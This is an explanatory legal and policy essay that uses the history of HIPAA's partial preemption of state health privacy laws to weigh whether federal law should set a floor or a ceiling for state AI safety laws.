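# What three decades of health privacy preemption suggest about federal preemption of state AI law

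## Preemption, HIPAA and the dispute over state AI laws

Congress and state legislatures can often regulate the same activity. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." Congress can preempt all state law on a subject or only some of it. The federal privacy rules made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) are an example of partial preemption, because they override weaker state laws on medical records but leave stricter ones in force. Congress is now debating whether to treat state laws on AI safety the same way or preempt them entirely.

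### How federal law displaces state law

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, and implied when courts find that intention in the federal law's structure and purpose. Courts infer preemption where federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room to add anything. They also infer it where federal and state law conflict, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

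*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists a uniform national system and a regulatory ceiling among the federal goals that a state law can obstruct. Obstruction is therefore hard to judge, because a court has to work out what Congress wanted before it can tell whether a stricter state law supplements federal law or obstructs it. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued under local law that a 1987 car should have had an airbag. Federal rules had required some form of automatic restraint in only a portion of that year's cars. The Supreme Court threw out the claim as preempted, even though the federal statute contained a clause preserving such lawsuits.

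Three forms of preemption matter for what follows.

Floor preemption overrides weaker state laws and lets stricter ones stand. For example, an employer in a state with a minimum wage above the federal one has to pay the state wage. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law group, cites the Clean Water Act, under which states may set tougher pollution standards than the federal ones but not looser ones.

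Ceiling preemption overrides stricter state laws as well, so that one standard applies nationwide. States cannot cap air fares, for example, because a federal statute bars them from regulating airlines' rates, routes or services. The federal standard can require very little. In the airline case, Congress had just removed most federal control over fares, and it barred state regulation so that states could not restore those controls.

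A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing certain laws for a set period, with or without a federal rule in their place. A temporary ban may become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years, then renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. A moratorium with no federal rule behind it also faces a constitutional objection. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorise sports betting, because preemption must regulate private parties and this law only gave orders to states. Defenders of a moratorium can answer that it gives companies a federal right to operate free of state rules, which is how the Court explained the Airline Deregulation Act in the same opinion.

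Real statutes mix these forms. Many contain a savings clause, a provision that protects some state law from preemption. A one-page guide from Duke University (2022) distinguishes savings clauses that allow state liability even when a company obeys the federal statute from those that preserve existing remedies, such as a right to sue. A law can therefore bar states from adding to the duties it imposes but preserve the right to sue, or allow stricter state duties but remove that right. The guide also lists sunset clauses, which automatically repeal a provision after a set time.

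### What HIPAA covers and requires

HIPAA itself contains few privacy rules. Congress gave itself three years, until August 1999, to write the rest, and instructed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to issue regulations if it did not. Congress missed the deadline, and HHS published a draft that November. HHS received more than 52,000 comments and issued the final regulation, the Privacy Rule, in December 2000. Most organisations had until 2003 to comply. *Health Privacy* (Aronovitz, 2001) gives the clearest early account of the rule. It is testimony that a director at the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, gave to a Senate committee a few weeks after the rule came out.

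The rule applies to covered entities: health plans, the clearinghouses that process claims between providers and insurers, and health care providers that send standard transactions such as claims electronically. It protects identifiable health information in any form, including paper and speech. Many organisations that hold such information fall outside the rule, including life insurers, workers' compensation carriers and websites that provide neither treatment nor insurance. A state law regulating such a website is not evidence that states build on a federal floor, because there is no federal health privacy standard for it to exceed.

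Patients may see and copy their records, ask for corrections, and get a history of certain disclosures. They receive written notice of how a provider or plan uses their information. They may ask for limits on disclosure, though a provider can generally refuse.

Covered entities must appoint a privacy official, train staff, and set up a way to handle complaints. Except for treatment, they must limit the information they use or share to the minimum necessary for the purpose. They need a patient's written authorisation for non-routine disclosures, such as those to a lender or a life insurer. They must also sign contracts that bind their business associates, the outside firms (billing companies, auditors, lawyers) that handle patient information for them. The December 2000 rule also required providers to obtain written consent for routine uses such as payment, but HHS dropped that requirement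 in 2002, before most organisations had to comply.

The government enforces HIPAA. A patient can complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which could at first impose civil penalties of $100 per violation, up to $25,000 a year; Congress raised the amounts in 2009. Knowing and improper disclosure is a crime. Patients have no private right of action, meaning they cannot sue under the federal rule. Aronovitz noted that they could still sue where state statute or common law allowed it, so HIPAA left much about remedies to the states from the start.

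Because HIPAA sets a floor, it preempts a state law only if that law is "contrary" to the federal rule and not "more stringent", which roughly means giving people more privacy or more rights over their information. HHS defines a state law as contrary if a covered entity could not comply with both it and the federal rule, or if it is an obstacle to the purposes of the federal scheme. In HHS's own example, a state forbids a disclosure of HIV status that the Privacy Rule permits but does not require. A hospital can obey both by not disclosing, so the state law is not preempted. A state law that forbade the hospital to show patients their own files would be contrary, because the hospital could not obey it and also honour the federal right of access.

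### An old quarrel and a new one

Patient groups and businesses disagreed about partial preemption before the rule took effect. Most of the 17 national organisations that Aronovitz's team contacted in January 2001 named it as a key issue. Every state already had some medical privacy law, usually a narrow one, such as a ban on disclosing AIDS test results; only a few protected records comprehensively. Patient groups wanted to keep those laws and leave room for more, while insurers and large employers wanted a single standard. The insurers and employers argued that working out which mix of federal and state rules applied in each place would be costly and complex, and that the federal rule would add another layer to the state laws they already had to follow.

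HHS's conduct gives the insurers' argument some support. The draft rule would have required the department to answer requests for opinions on preemption. HHS withdrew that provision because it expected so many requests that they would crowd out its other help to regulated organisations. It left the analysis to each covered entity, which it did not consider an unreasonable burden. Still, the insurers' claims were predictions by interested parties in 2001, when the rule was a month old and nobody had measured its effects.

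The dispute over state AI laws is similar. States have passed safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and federal proposals range from freezing such laws to keeping the stricter ones. The bluntest proposal was a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 budget bill, which the Institute for Law & AI said would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Congress removed it before passing the bill and also removed preemption language from a defense bill (Shachar, Blumenthal and colleagues, *Preemption at the Intersection of Health Care and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A bipartisan House draft then combined federal duties with a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) includes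 three state laws on frontier developers among those the draft could have displaced. In July 2026, the draft's two sponsors introduced a bill that would set what the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte calls "a uniform national standard" on catastrophic risk, which is close to a ceiling. An outline from November 2026 is at the other end of the range. One of its sponsors calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

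### What would count as evidence

Both camps make claims that can be partly tested against the history of HIPAA. In its March 2026 recommendations, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House warns of "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations" and asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning policy group, wants a strong federal floor that preserves state authority. The usual argument for leaving states free is that they can try different rules. In *Tying the Hands of States*, the consumer group PIRG argues that other states can copy a policy that works, and that a failed one can be fixed before it affects residents of all fifty.

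To judge whether HIPAA's history favours either side, it helps to separate three kinds of cost. A hospital chain that operates in ten states pays to comply with the federal rule, to meet state requirements that go beyond it, and to manage ten versions at once, through lawyers' time, separate forms and separate training. A federal ceiling would leave the first cost unchanged. It would remove the second, along with whatever protection the stricter state requirements gave patients. Only the third, the cost of coping with variation, brings no benefit. A large figure for HIPAA's total cost therefore does not alone show whether a floor or a ceiling is better, because most of that total might remain under either.

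The history of health privacy law would support a federal floor for AI if states had passed laws stricter than the federal minimum, if those laws had given people something the federal rule did not (or had served as models for other states or Congress), and if the burden of differing state laws had been modest compared with those gains. Having many state statutes would not be enough, since legislatures can pass laws that change very little.

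The HIPAA record would support a federal ceiling only if differences between states had caused large problems, such as slower transfer of patient records across state lines or years of litigation over which law applies. The federal rule would also have to have kept up with events without help from the states. If HHS had let the rule age while states filled the gaps, a ceiling would have brought savings but locked in the protections of 2000, a loss that no compliance survey would measure.

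The evidence could also favour neither a floor nor a ceiling. The costs and benefits might be small, or nobody might have measured them well enough to compare. The effects might also come from particular provisions, such as a consent requirement or a right to sue, and then the content of the rules would matter more than the choice between floor and ceiling. Much of the variation among state laws also predates HIPAA, and the floor is responsible only for leaving that part in place.

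HIPAA offers no direct evidence about a moratorium on state laws without a federal rule, because Congress never stopped states from passing stricter health privacy laws. Its timetable is still suggestive. If Congress had frozen state law in 1996 on the promise of a federal standard, patients would have waited more than six years before anyone had to comply with that standard.

This evidence comes from one statute in one industry. HIPAA's privacy rules have never operated as a general ceiling on state law, so nobody can directly observe what such a ceiling would have done. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy research institute, looked more broadly, comparing AI preemption with the treatment of several earlier technologies. It concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary, that the case for federal regulation was strongest in the development of AI models, and that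 state experiments with transparency rules might still be valuable in the near term. Because these conclusions vary with the activity regulated, they are a reason not to expect a simple answer from health privacy.

The available evidence is of several kinds, each with its own weaknesses. The legal texts establish what Congress and HHS chose, and theory gives reasons to expect uniform or varied rules to do better under particular conditions. Forecasts and surveys provide figures on compliance, but survey respondents often had a stake in the result. Statistical studies compare outcomes across states with different privacy laws, but states choose their laws for reasons that may also affect those outcomes. Court decisions cover only the disputes that somebody thought worth the expense of a lawsuit. Histories of individual states show what legislatures did with the freedom they had, but the states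 interesting enough to write about are rarely typical. Some federal rules on health data do apply uniformly, and they are the closest thing here to a control group. Even if the evidence gave a clear answer for hospitals and insurers, applying it to frontier AI developers would require a separate argument, because there are far fewer of them and their mistakes could harm people in states that never regulated them.

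## The text of HIPAA's preemption rule and why Congress chose it

Congress set HIPAA's floor in two provisions. Section 1178 of the Social Security Act, which HIPAA added, contains the general rule that federal health data standards override any contrary state law, followed by a list of exceptions. One exception is for state laws on the privacy of health information, and Congress tied it to section 264(c)(2) of HIPAA, which bars HHS from overriding a contrary state law whose requirements are "more stringent" than the federal ones. Congress left HHS to define "contrary" and "more stringent", and the definitions are in sections 160.201 to 160.205 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

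### The test step by step

When a hospital's lawyer checks whether a state rule on medical records still binds the hospital, almost any kind of rule can count as state law. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Preemption of State Law* (2011), HHS includes constitutions, statutes, regulations and common law, the rules that judges develop case by case.

The lawyer first checks whether the state rule is contrary to the Privacy Rule, meaning that it is impossible to obey both or that the state rule is an obstacle to the Privacy Rule's purposes. If it is not contrary, federal law does not preempt it and the hospital obeys both. Most stricter state laws survive at this step, before anyone has to decide whether they are stricter, because the Privacy Rule mostly permits disclosures rather than requiring them. It requires a covered entity to disclose information only when patients ask for their own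 records or when HHS is checking compliance. If a state bans any other disclosure, as in HHS's HIV example, the hospital can obey both laws by not disclosing. In *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"*, HHS calls a state law that is both stricter and contrary "the unusual case".

If the state rule is contrary, the lawyer asks whether it relates to the privacy of health information and is more stringent. A rule relates to privacy if that is its specific purpose, or if it affects privacy "in a direct, clear, and substantial way". It is more stringent if it meets at least one of six criteria:

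1. It prohibits or restricts a use or disclosure that the Privacy Rule would permit. Restrictions on showing patients their own information do not count, and neither do restrictions on disclosures that HHS needs to check compliance.
2. It gives patients greater rights to see or amend their records.
3. It gives patients more information about uses, disclosures, rights and remedies.
4. Where a patient's express permission is at issue, it narrows the scope or duration of that permission, adds protections around it, or makes the circumstances less coercive.
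5. It requires organisations to keep or report more detailed records of disclosures, or to keep them for longer.
6. On any other matter, it provides greater privacy protection.

Some commenters on the draft had suggested a simpler test, under which the law most protective of privacy would apply. HHS thought that test gave too little guidance, according to *HIPAA Regulations*, the law firm Bricker Graydon's reprint of the rules with HHS's answers to public comments. The sixth criterion has some of the same vagueness, since it covers everything the first five don't and gives little guidance on how to measure protection.

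A contrary state law that fails the stringency test may still survive. Laws stay in force automatically if they provide for reporting disease, injury, child abuse, births or deaths, for public health surveillance, or for state access to health plans' information for audits, monitoring or licensing. Any other such law needs an exception from the Secretary of HHS. Congress listed grounds for these exceptions, such as preventing fraud and regulating insurance, and then added "for other purposes". HHS agreed with commenters who warned that such broad grounds would let weak state laws override the federal standards. It narrowed the open-ended ground to a compelling need related to public health, safety or welfare, which the Secretary must weigh against the intrusion on privacy. A separate ground covers laws that mainly regulate controlled substances.

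Anyone may ask for an exception, but a state must ask through its governor or the governor's designee. The federal rule applies while HHS considers the request. Some commenters pointed out that a long-standing state law could therefore lapse during the review and then come back into force. They wanted HHS to presume state laws valid until it ruled. HHS replied that Congress had set the opposite presumption, according to the answers Bricker Graydon reprints.

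Because of these exceptions, the strictest privacy law does not always apply. Several of the state laws that Congress exempted from preemption require people to disclose medical information. HHS also deferred to the states on whether parents may see a child's records, whichever way a state had decided, although some commenters wanted it to override laws that gave minors less privacy.

The exception for stricter state laws does not give states new powers. Another federal statute, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), already blocks many state laws from applying to employers' benefit plans. HHS believed that HIPAA does not remove that block, but it left the final decision to the courts.

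### Three invented state laws

A state might give hospitals ten days to hand over a patient's records, while the federal limit is 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. A hospital that delivers in ten days obeys both laws, so the state law is not contrary and stays in force. HHS uses a faster deadline as an example of a more stringent law, but whether a state law is more stringent matters for preemption only if it is contrary. Deadlines like these are nested requirements, meaning that whoever meets the strictest also meets all the others. A hospital chain could adopt the ten-day limit everywhere and run a single procedure, though it would then work faster than it has to in most states.

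Now suppose a second state lets hospitals give diagnoses to life insurers without asking the patient. The Privacy Rule requires the patient's written authorisation. Since the state law only permits the disclosure, a hospital can obey both laws by getting the authorisation first, so the state law may not be contrary to HIPAA, though a court might still call it an obstacle to HIPAA's purposes. If it is contrary, it meets none of the six criteria. The exceptions for public health and audits do not fit, and HHS would be unlikely to treat a life insurer's convenience as a compelling need. Either way, the hospital has to get the authorisation.

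If the state instead *orders* hospitals to send the diagnoses, a hospital could obey both laws by sending them, because the Privacy Rule generally allows disclosures that another law requires. HHS explained in its 1997 recommendations to Congress, *Confidentiality of Individually Identifiable Health Information*, that a federal permission to disclose should not become a new excuse for refusing a disclosure that other laws required. A state can therefore lower privacy below the federal floor by requiring a disclosure, but not by merely allowing it. If Congress copied HIPAA's structure for another subject, it would have to decide whether to copy this gap too.

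A third state passes a law with two clauses. One requires a patient's written consent before a hospital shares records with another hospital for treatment. The other tells hospitals to delete their logs of disclosures after two years. The Privacy Rule does not require consent for treatment, so the consent clause is stricter, and a hospital can obey both laws by getting the signature. But patients have a federal right to a list of certain disclosures over the previous six years, and a hospital that has deleted its logs cannot provide one. The deletion clause is therefore contrary to the federal rule, and it is less stringent under the fifth criterion, so federal law preempts it. The state's legislators may have thought that deletion protected privacy, because a log of who received a patient's file can be revealing. That argument is hard to make under HHS's criteria, which treat longer record-keeping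 as more protective.

### Clause by clause, with no referee

The third hospital follows state law on consent and the federal rule on logs. Hawaii tried to avoid that sort of result. It had recently passed a comprehensive health privacy law, and its lieutenant governor's office asked HHS to exempt the state entirely. The office argued that the law was stricter as a whole and that the severity of its penalties deserved special weight. HHS refused because it read the statute as requiring a provision-by-provision comparison. It also doubted that anyone could say where a comparison of two whole bodies of law should stop.

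Other commenters made a better version of Hawaii's argument. They said a law's clauses depend on one another, so enforcing only some of them could distort the law or open loopholes. HHS answered that each provision usually reflects its own policy choice, which an overall comparison would ignore. Both points have merit. If the invented state allowed short log retention to compensate hospitals for the consent rule, a clause-by-clause comparison would remove that concession while still holding hospitals to the consent rule. But comparing whole laws would let a state trade away a federal right, for instance by denying patients their records while imposing heavy fines for leaks. Comparing clause by clause protects every federal right, but it makes it harder to work out what the law requires.

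HHS's draft included penalties among the criteria for judging whether a state law is more stringent than HIPAA. One commenter asked whether a private right of action counted as a greater penalty. HHS dropped the criterion as confusing and said that a state law letting people sue does not conflict with HIPAA's fines and prison terms.

Many commenters wanted HHS to compare HIPAA with each state's laws before anyone had to comply. HHS declined because of the workload and because its opinions would not bind the courts, the same reasons it had dropped advisory opinions. In an answer on its website, HHS (2003) said that it "will not make determinations" on whether a state law is more stringent. It decides whether a law is contrary only when it considers a request for an exception. Each organisation's lawyers have to work out the rest, and judges decide if somebody sues. HHS did suggest that it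 might consider legal ambiguity when deciding whether to impose a penalty.

*Medical Records Confidentiality* (Redhead, Relyea and Stevens, 2000) describes another design that Congress had before it. H.R. 1941, a House bill, also set a floor but let people ask HHS whether a particular state law gave greater protection. Anyone who relied on the answer would generally have been safe from penalties unless a court had ruled the other way. That protection addresses the objection that official opinions do not bind judges, so the bill offered a real alternative to what HHS did. Even a non-binding list would have spared many organisations from paying for the same research. Trade groups could do some of that work, and the American Medical Association told Aronovitz's team that state medical associations would probably help analyse each state's laws. Part of the legal cost that hospitals blame on HIPAA's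 floor therefore comes from the lack of an official body to answer these questions, which a law that sets a floor could provide.

### How the floor became the default

Congress had debated medical privacy before HIPAA. In its 1997 recommendations, HHS mentioned comprehensive bills by Senators Bennett and Leahy and Representatives McDermott and Condit. It also quoted a description of state medical privacy law as "a morass of erratic law". A national commission had recommended a uniform state act in 1985, but only two states had adopted it by 1997.

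In HIPAA, Congress put off deciding whether federal privacy standards should override stricter state laws. It gave HHS 12 months to recommend standards and gave itself three years to pass a privacy law. If Congress missed its deadline, HHS would issue regulations, which could not override stricter state laws. That limit applied only to the regulations, so Congress could still pass a law overriding stricter state laws at any time.

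HHS Secretary Donna Shalala also recommended that the legislation set a floor. Many states had written laws on HIV and mental health records "after wide public debate to suit local needs", and HHS thought the federal government could learn from their experience. HHS conceded that a single national standard might be simpler to administer and might even serve some privacy interests better, but it preferred state freedom "at this time". Before anyone had results to defend, HHS also set fair tests for what might justify a single national law later: double regulation that impaired health care or payment systems, breaches of confidentiality because people misunderstood which law applied, or patients left unsure of their rights.

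In March 1999, Pew Charitable Trusts' *States, Congress Weigh Medical Privacy Safeguards* reported around 230 medical privacy bills in some 35 state legislatures. One interviewee said states were moving ahead to show Congress that it should not preempt their laws. If so, some of that activity was a response to the threat of preemption, and the number of bills is a poor measure of how much states experiment when Congress leaves them alone.

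Bills in Congress took several approaches to preemption. Redhead and colleagues list the Leahy–Kennedy bill (S. 573) and H.R. 1941 among those with a floor. Two House bills, H.R. 2455 and H.R. 2470, came close to a ceiling because they would have displaced state laws on any matter they covered, with exceptions such as laws on parents' access to children's records. S. 578, from Senators Jeffords and Dodd, would have kept existing state laws that were at least as protective as the federal one. Once the act took effect, 18 months after passage, it would have blocked new state privacy laws except on a few subjects, including public health and mental health.

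Accounts disagree about how much state law Senator Bennett's bill, S. 881, would preempt. Redhead and colleagues describe it as overriding weaker or conflicting state laws, which sounds like a floor. Seachrist (1999) reports in *Medical privacy moving to forefront of Senate agenda* that drug and biotechnology trade groups praised it for preempting state law completely. Bennett's remarks fit the trade groups' reading. He called himself a champion of states' rights but treated preemption as a management question, because health services cross state lines and "this confusing, contradictory and complex patchwork of state laws doesn't work". The head of the biotechnology trade group wanted every site in a clinical trial to follow the same privacy standard.

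Leahy answered that federal consumer protections in finance and communications set floors, and that health should follow the same tradition. He was broadly right about that tradition. A quarter of a century later, the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption and Privacy Law* (2025) still found that Congress had largely left state consumer privacy laws in place. Senator Wellstone of Minnesota told Bennett that he would find it hard to preempt his own state's "very strong" law. But Minnesota's experience could also be used to argue for preemption. A commenter on HHS's draft cited a 1999 report by Congress's audit agency with evidence that the state's strict confidentiality laws had halted the collection of data comparing the quality of health care. The problem came from the strictness of Minnesota's laws rather than from variation among states, so making them the national standard would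 have caused the same problem in every state.

In May 1999, O'Keefe (1999) told a House committee that Congress should set a minimum without eliminating existing state protections. O'Keefe also wanted Congress to give states a way to measure their laws against the federal standard, a job HHS later declined. By then, a compromise version of the Senate bill, S. 578, had won little support, and the Senate committee postponed its drafting session from 25 May to 9 June, according to *Privacy legislation suffers Congressional setback*.

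Pew and Seachrist both expected preemption to be the hardest fight, but the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Medical Records Privacy Discussed at Senate Committee Hearing*, written the following year, attributes the failure to two other disputes, over whether patients could sue and whether parents could see a minor's records over the minor's objection. The House never considered a similar bill. The deadline of 21 August 1999 passed, and HHS began writing regulations under the 1996 instruction to leave stricter state laws alone.

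In 1996, Congress accepted a floor as the fallback. Its members then could not agree on anything to replace it, so they never voted in 1999 to prefer a floor to a ceiling. HHS reasonably read the 1996 clause as showing a preference for keeping stronger state laws, but the clause's survival is much weaker evidence that Congress thought it was working.

### Later attempts to change or copy the rule

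Health plans and providers asked HHS to override state privacy laws as broadly as possible, and predicted that a federal floor would invite litigation. According to Bricker Graydon's reprint, HHS replied that Congress had made the choice and that HHS agreed with it. HHS also explained why federal standards are uniform for electronic billing formats but not for privacy. States had mostly left billing formats alone, but every state already regulated the privacy of some medical information. By that account, the floor owes as much to timing as to principle, since states were already regulating health privacy when Congress acted.

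In 2005 and 2006 Congress debated bills to promote electronic health records, and the question of a single national privacy standard came up again, but none of the bills became law. Congress legislated on the subject in 2009, in the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act (HITECH), which strengthened HIPAA's privacy and security requirements. The U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* applies HIPAA's preemption rule, section 1178, to HITECH's requirements in the same way as to HIPAA's.

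When HHS updated its regulations to match in 2013, commenters again complained of confusion and expense as more health care organisations worked across state lines. This time some asked HHS to help states coordinate their disclosure rules, and HHS again pointed to the statute. It did revise the definitions, and the wording in J. J. Keller's *160.202 Definitions* (2023) counts a state law as contrary if a business associate, not just a covered entity, could not obey both it and federal law. A billing company with clients in twenty states may now have to apply the same test as the hospitals it serves.

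Industry kept asking for stronger preemption. The American Hospital Association says in *Cassidy proposes ways to strengthen health data privacy* that it urged Congress to "strengthen HIPAA preemption" in response to a request for ideas from Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, the senior Republican on the Senate health committee. Cassidy then wrote a bill that keeps HIPAA's federal floor and extends it.

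The U.S. Senate's *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) would direct HHS to write rules for health information that HIPAA doesn't cover, such as data from fitness trackers and health apps. Section 9 of the bill applies HIPAA's preemption rule, section 160.203, to the new requirements "in the same manner and to the same extent." According to the Senate HELP Committee's summary of the bill, *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, this would generally preserve stricter state laws.

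On 30 July 2026 the committee approved a heavily rewritten version of the bill by 22 votes to 0. According to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), no member spoke against the bill or offered an amendment other than the rewrite. Budhraja's *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA* (2026) quotes the preemption sentence from section 6 of the new text, so it survived the rewrite. At the start of September the bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House. The unanimous vote suggests that none of the 22 senators thought the floor was a reason to stop the bill, but it does not show that they compared a floor with a ceiling, because they were voting on the whole package.

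The federal bill would add another layer of rules for companies that hold health data. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* predicts that the consumer health privacy laws of Washington and Nevada would remain in force. Washington's law lets people sue, though the federal bill would not, so a health app could answer to HHS, the Federal Trade Commission and private plaintiffs over the same data.

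The borrowed sentence may also be a poor fit for Cassidy's bill. Section 160.203 protects more stringent state laws from preemption only when they conflict with the privacy standards in one named part of HIPAA's regulations. The bill would have HHS write security and breach notification standards too, so a company could argue that a contrary state security law gets no protection, however strict it is. The words "in the same manner" could be read to cover such a law or to limit the exception to privacy. If Congress passes the bill as it stands, HHS or the courts will have to decide which reading applies.

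## What theory predicts about uniform and varied rules

HIPAA's floor survived largely by default, but economists and legal scholars have asked when one national rule should do better than many. They often start from the idea that the most local government able to handle a problem should regulate it, provided that the costs and benefits of its rules fall within its borders. Bellia (2009), in *Federalization in Information Privacy Law*, calls this the matching principle. When a factory's smoke drifts into the next state, its home state doesn't suffer all of the harm, so that state's rules will be too lax. A government that answers to people in both states should set the rules instead.

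### The case for one rule

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), argues that national rules work best in markets with large economies of scale, such as aviation and drug development. It includes the development of large AI models, because developers spend heavily up front and can then serve each extra customer cheaply. The case for national rules is also stronger for networks such as telephones and payments, because a network that breaks up at state lines is worth less to everyone on it. Medical records are partly like this, because a patient's file is more useful if a hospital in another state can receive it.

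A national regulator can also gather expertise in one place. The Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists, and few states could build a similar staff. This argument is weaker for health privacy, because deciding when a hospital needs a patient's signature requires less scientific expertise than approving a drug.

State laws can also burden people in other states, who had no vote on them. One state's lax rules are less of a worry in privacy than in pollution, because each state can regulate how companies treat its own residents' data. But companies then have to find out where each customer lives and label that person's data with the rules that apply. In Bellia's view, whether this burden justifies federal action depends on how much it costs.

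One strict state can also set the rule for everyone. Since 2004 California has required websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy. Any website with a national audience will comply, and customers in every state share the cost, whether or not they value privacy as much as Californians do. Bellia considers this a sound reason for Congress to look at the matter, but not proof that it must act. Congress might decide that California's rule is a good national standard, or that it costs almost nothing to follow.

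Some scholars think the benefits of such spillovers outweigh the drawbacks. Gerken (2015), in *Living Under Someone Else's Law (continued)*, accepts that the drawbacks are real but argues that spillovers are a natural part of an integrated country, that preventing them would sacrifice too much, and that they also benefit democracy. Gerken and Dawson, in *Living Under Someone Else's Law*, give the example of Vermont, which required labels on genetically modified food even from producers with no facilities in the state. The law did force a national decision, but not the one Vermont's legislators had hoped for. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, it had been in force for less than a month when President Obama signed a federal statute replacing it with a far weaker standard.

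Supporters of state regulation concede part of the case for uniformity. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption Part Two* allows for preemption in rare cases, usually when states' physical requirements clash or when different rules destroy large economies of scale in production. Privacy rules seldom impose clashing physical requirements, because a hospital chain can print different forms for different states, whereas a car has only one exhaust system.

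### The case for letting rules differ

People in different states may want different rules, and a single national rule cannot suit them all. Under the theory of competitive federalism, people can move to the state whose laws they prefer, which gives every state a reason to satisfy its residents. Few people would move over the confidentiality of their medical records, but residents can still press their own legislature for the laws they want.

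Competition between states could also do harm if they weakened their laws to attract business. Schwartz (2009), in *Preemption and Privacy*, found no such race to the bottom in privacy: California's strict laws had not led Nevada or any other state to pass weaker ones. Even if such a race occurred, a federal floor would prevent states from going below the federal minimum.

Letting rules differ also provides some insurance against a bad national rule, and the choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling matters most here. Congress might set a floor because it fears states will be too lax, or a ceiling because it fears they will be too strict, but Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that the two differ in more than direction. A floor leaves state legislatures, regulators and courts free to add protection, while a ceiling, as most people use the word, leaves them no choice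 because the federal standard is both the minimum and the maximum. Buzbee therefore prefers the term "unitary federal choice" to "ceiling".

The difference matters when the federal rule is wrong, and Buzbee lists common reasons why it might be: legislators and agencies act slowly, work from poor or outdated information, and may come under the influence of the industries they regulate. Suppose HHS had given hospitals 90 days to hand over a patient's records, and this was far too long. Any state could shorten the deadline if the federal rule were a floor, and its hospitals would soon find out whether the shorter one was practical. Under a ceiling, patients everywhere would have to wait for HHS or Congress to change it.

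Free-market advocates reply that a ceiling is supposed to prevent further choices so that manufacturers can plan without worrying that a state will change the rules. A floor cannot offer that certainty, and Buzbee (2009) acknowledges that companies under a floor often face overlapping demands from several lawmakers.

A floor also lets states correct only federal rules that are too weak, not ones that are too strict. Bellia points out that states can experiment only by regulating more. If HHS had set the deadline at three days and hospitals could not meet it, no state could have tried ten. Bellia adds that Congress is most likely to set a floor when it thinks states regulate too little, and that it is then more likely to regulate too much than too little. If so, a floor lets states correct the less likely mistake. The consent requirement for routine uses that HHS dropped from the HIPAA rules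 in 2002 is an example of the other mistake, and no state could have relaxed it.

### Two readings of federal privacy law

Schwartz and Bellia interpret the history of American privacy law differently in essays published side by side in the *Yale Law Journal*. Schwartz treats states as the main innovators. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people about breaches of their data. By early 2009 another 44 states had similar laws, while Congress still could not agree on a bill. Schwartz argues that a broad federal privacy law that set a ceiling on state protections would block such experiments and be hard to amend. As a warning, Schwartz cites the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions, which has barely adapted to new conditions and prevents states from filling the gaps.

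Bellia answers that many state privacy laws copy or extend federal ones, so their number is not strong evidence that states are innovating. Congress sometimes acts first, as it did when it passed the Video Privacy Protection Act in 1988, soon after a Washington newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Each state could have regulated its own video shops without affecting anyone elsewhere, so the matching principle gives Congress no reason to act. Bellia thinks Congress's role was instead to declare that people throughout the country could expect their rental records to stay private.

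Bellia and Schwartz disagree less about policy. Both oppose a federal law that would replace stricter state laws as well as the separate federal privacy laws for each industry. Bellia thinks ceilings should be rare, while Schwartz accepts some in single industries. Neither is troubled by laws like HIPAA, which sets a floor in one industry.

Bellia has the better argument about how to read a long list of state laws. A count of the state health privacy laws passed since 2000 would not show whether states tried things that Congress and HHS had not, or whether anyone learned from the results.

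### Are states really laboratories?

Justice Louis Brandeis made the best-known case for state experiments in a 1932 dissent, which compared a state to a laboratory that could test new policies "without risk to the rest of the country." Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, uses this idea to object that the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have ended the states' role as testing grounds. Critics doubt that states play this role very often.

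A state that tries a new policy pays for it, and its politicians have to face their voters if it fails. Other states can copy the policy for free if it works. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) uses this kind of political risk to argue that a federal system may produce fewer new policies than a centralised one. Andrews (2015) describes later work by Steven Callander of Stanford, who argues that states may not want to pay for trials if rival states can copy the successful ones.

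States pass laws mainly for their own residents. A legislature that tightens the rules on mental health records is trying to protect local patients, and whatever other states learn from it is a by-product. This is a good reason to expect too few state experiments, but a federal ceiling would not necessarily produce more. Under a ceiling, Congress would have to arrange the experiments itself. It could do so, since central governments often apply different policies in different regions, and it would have reason to count the benefits to all fifty states. In economists' models, central governments do better when there are many similar local governments, but local governments may do better when there are several new policies to try.

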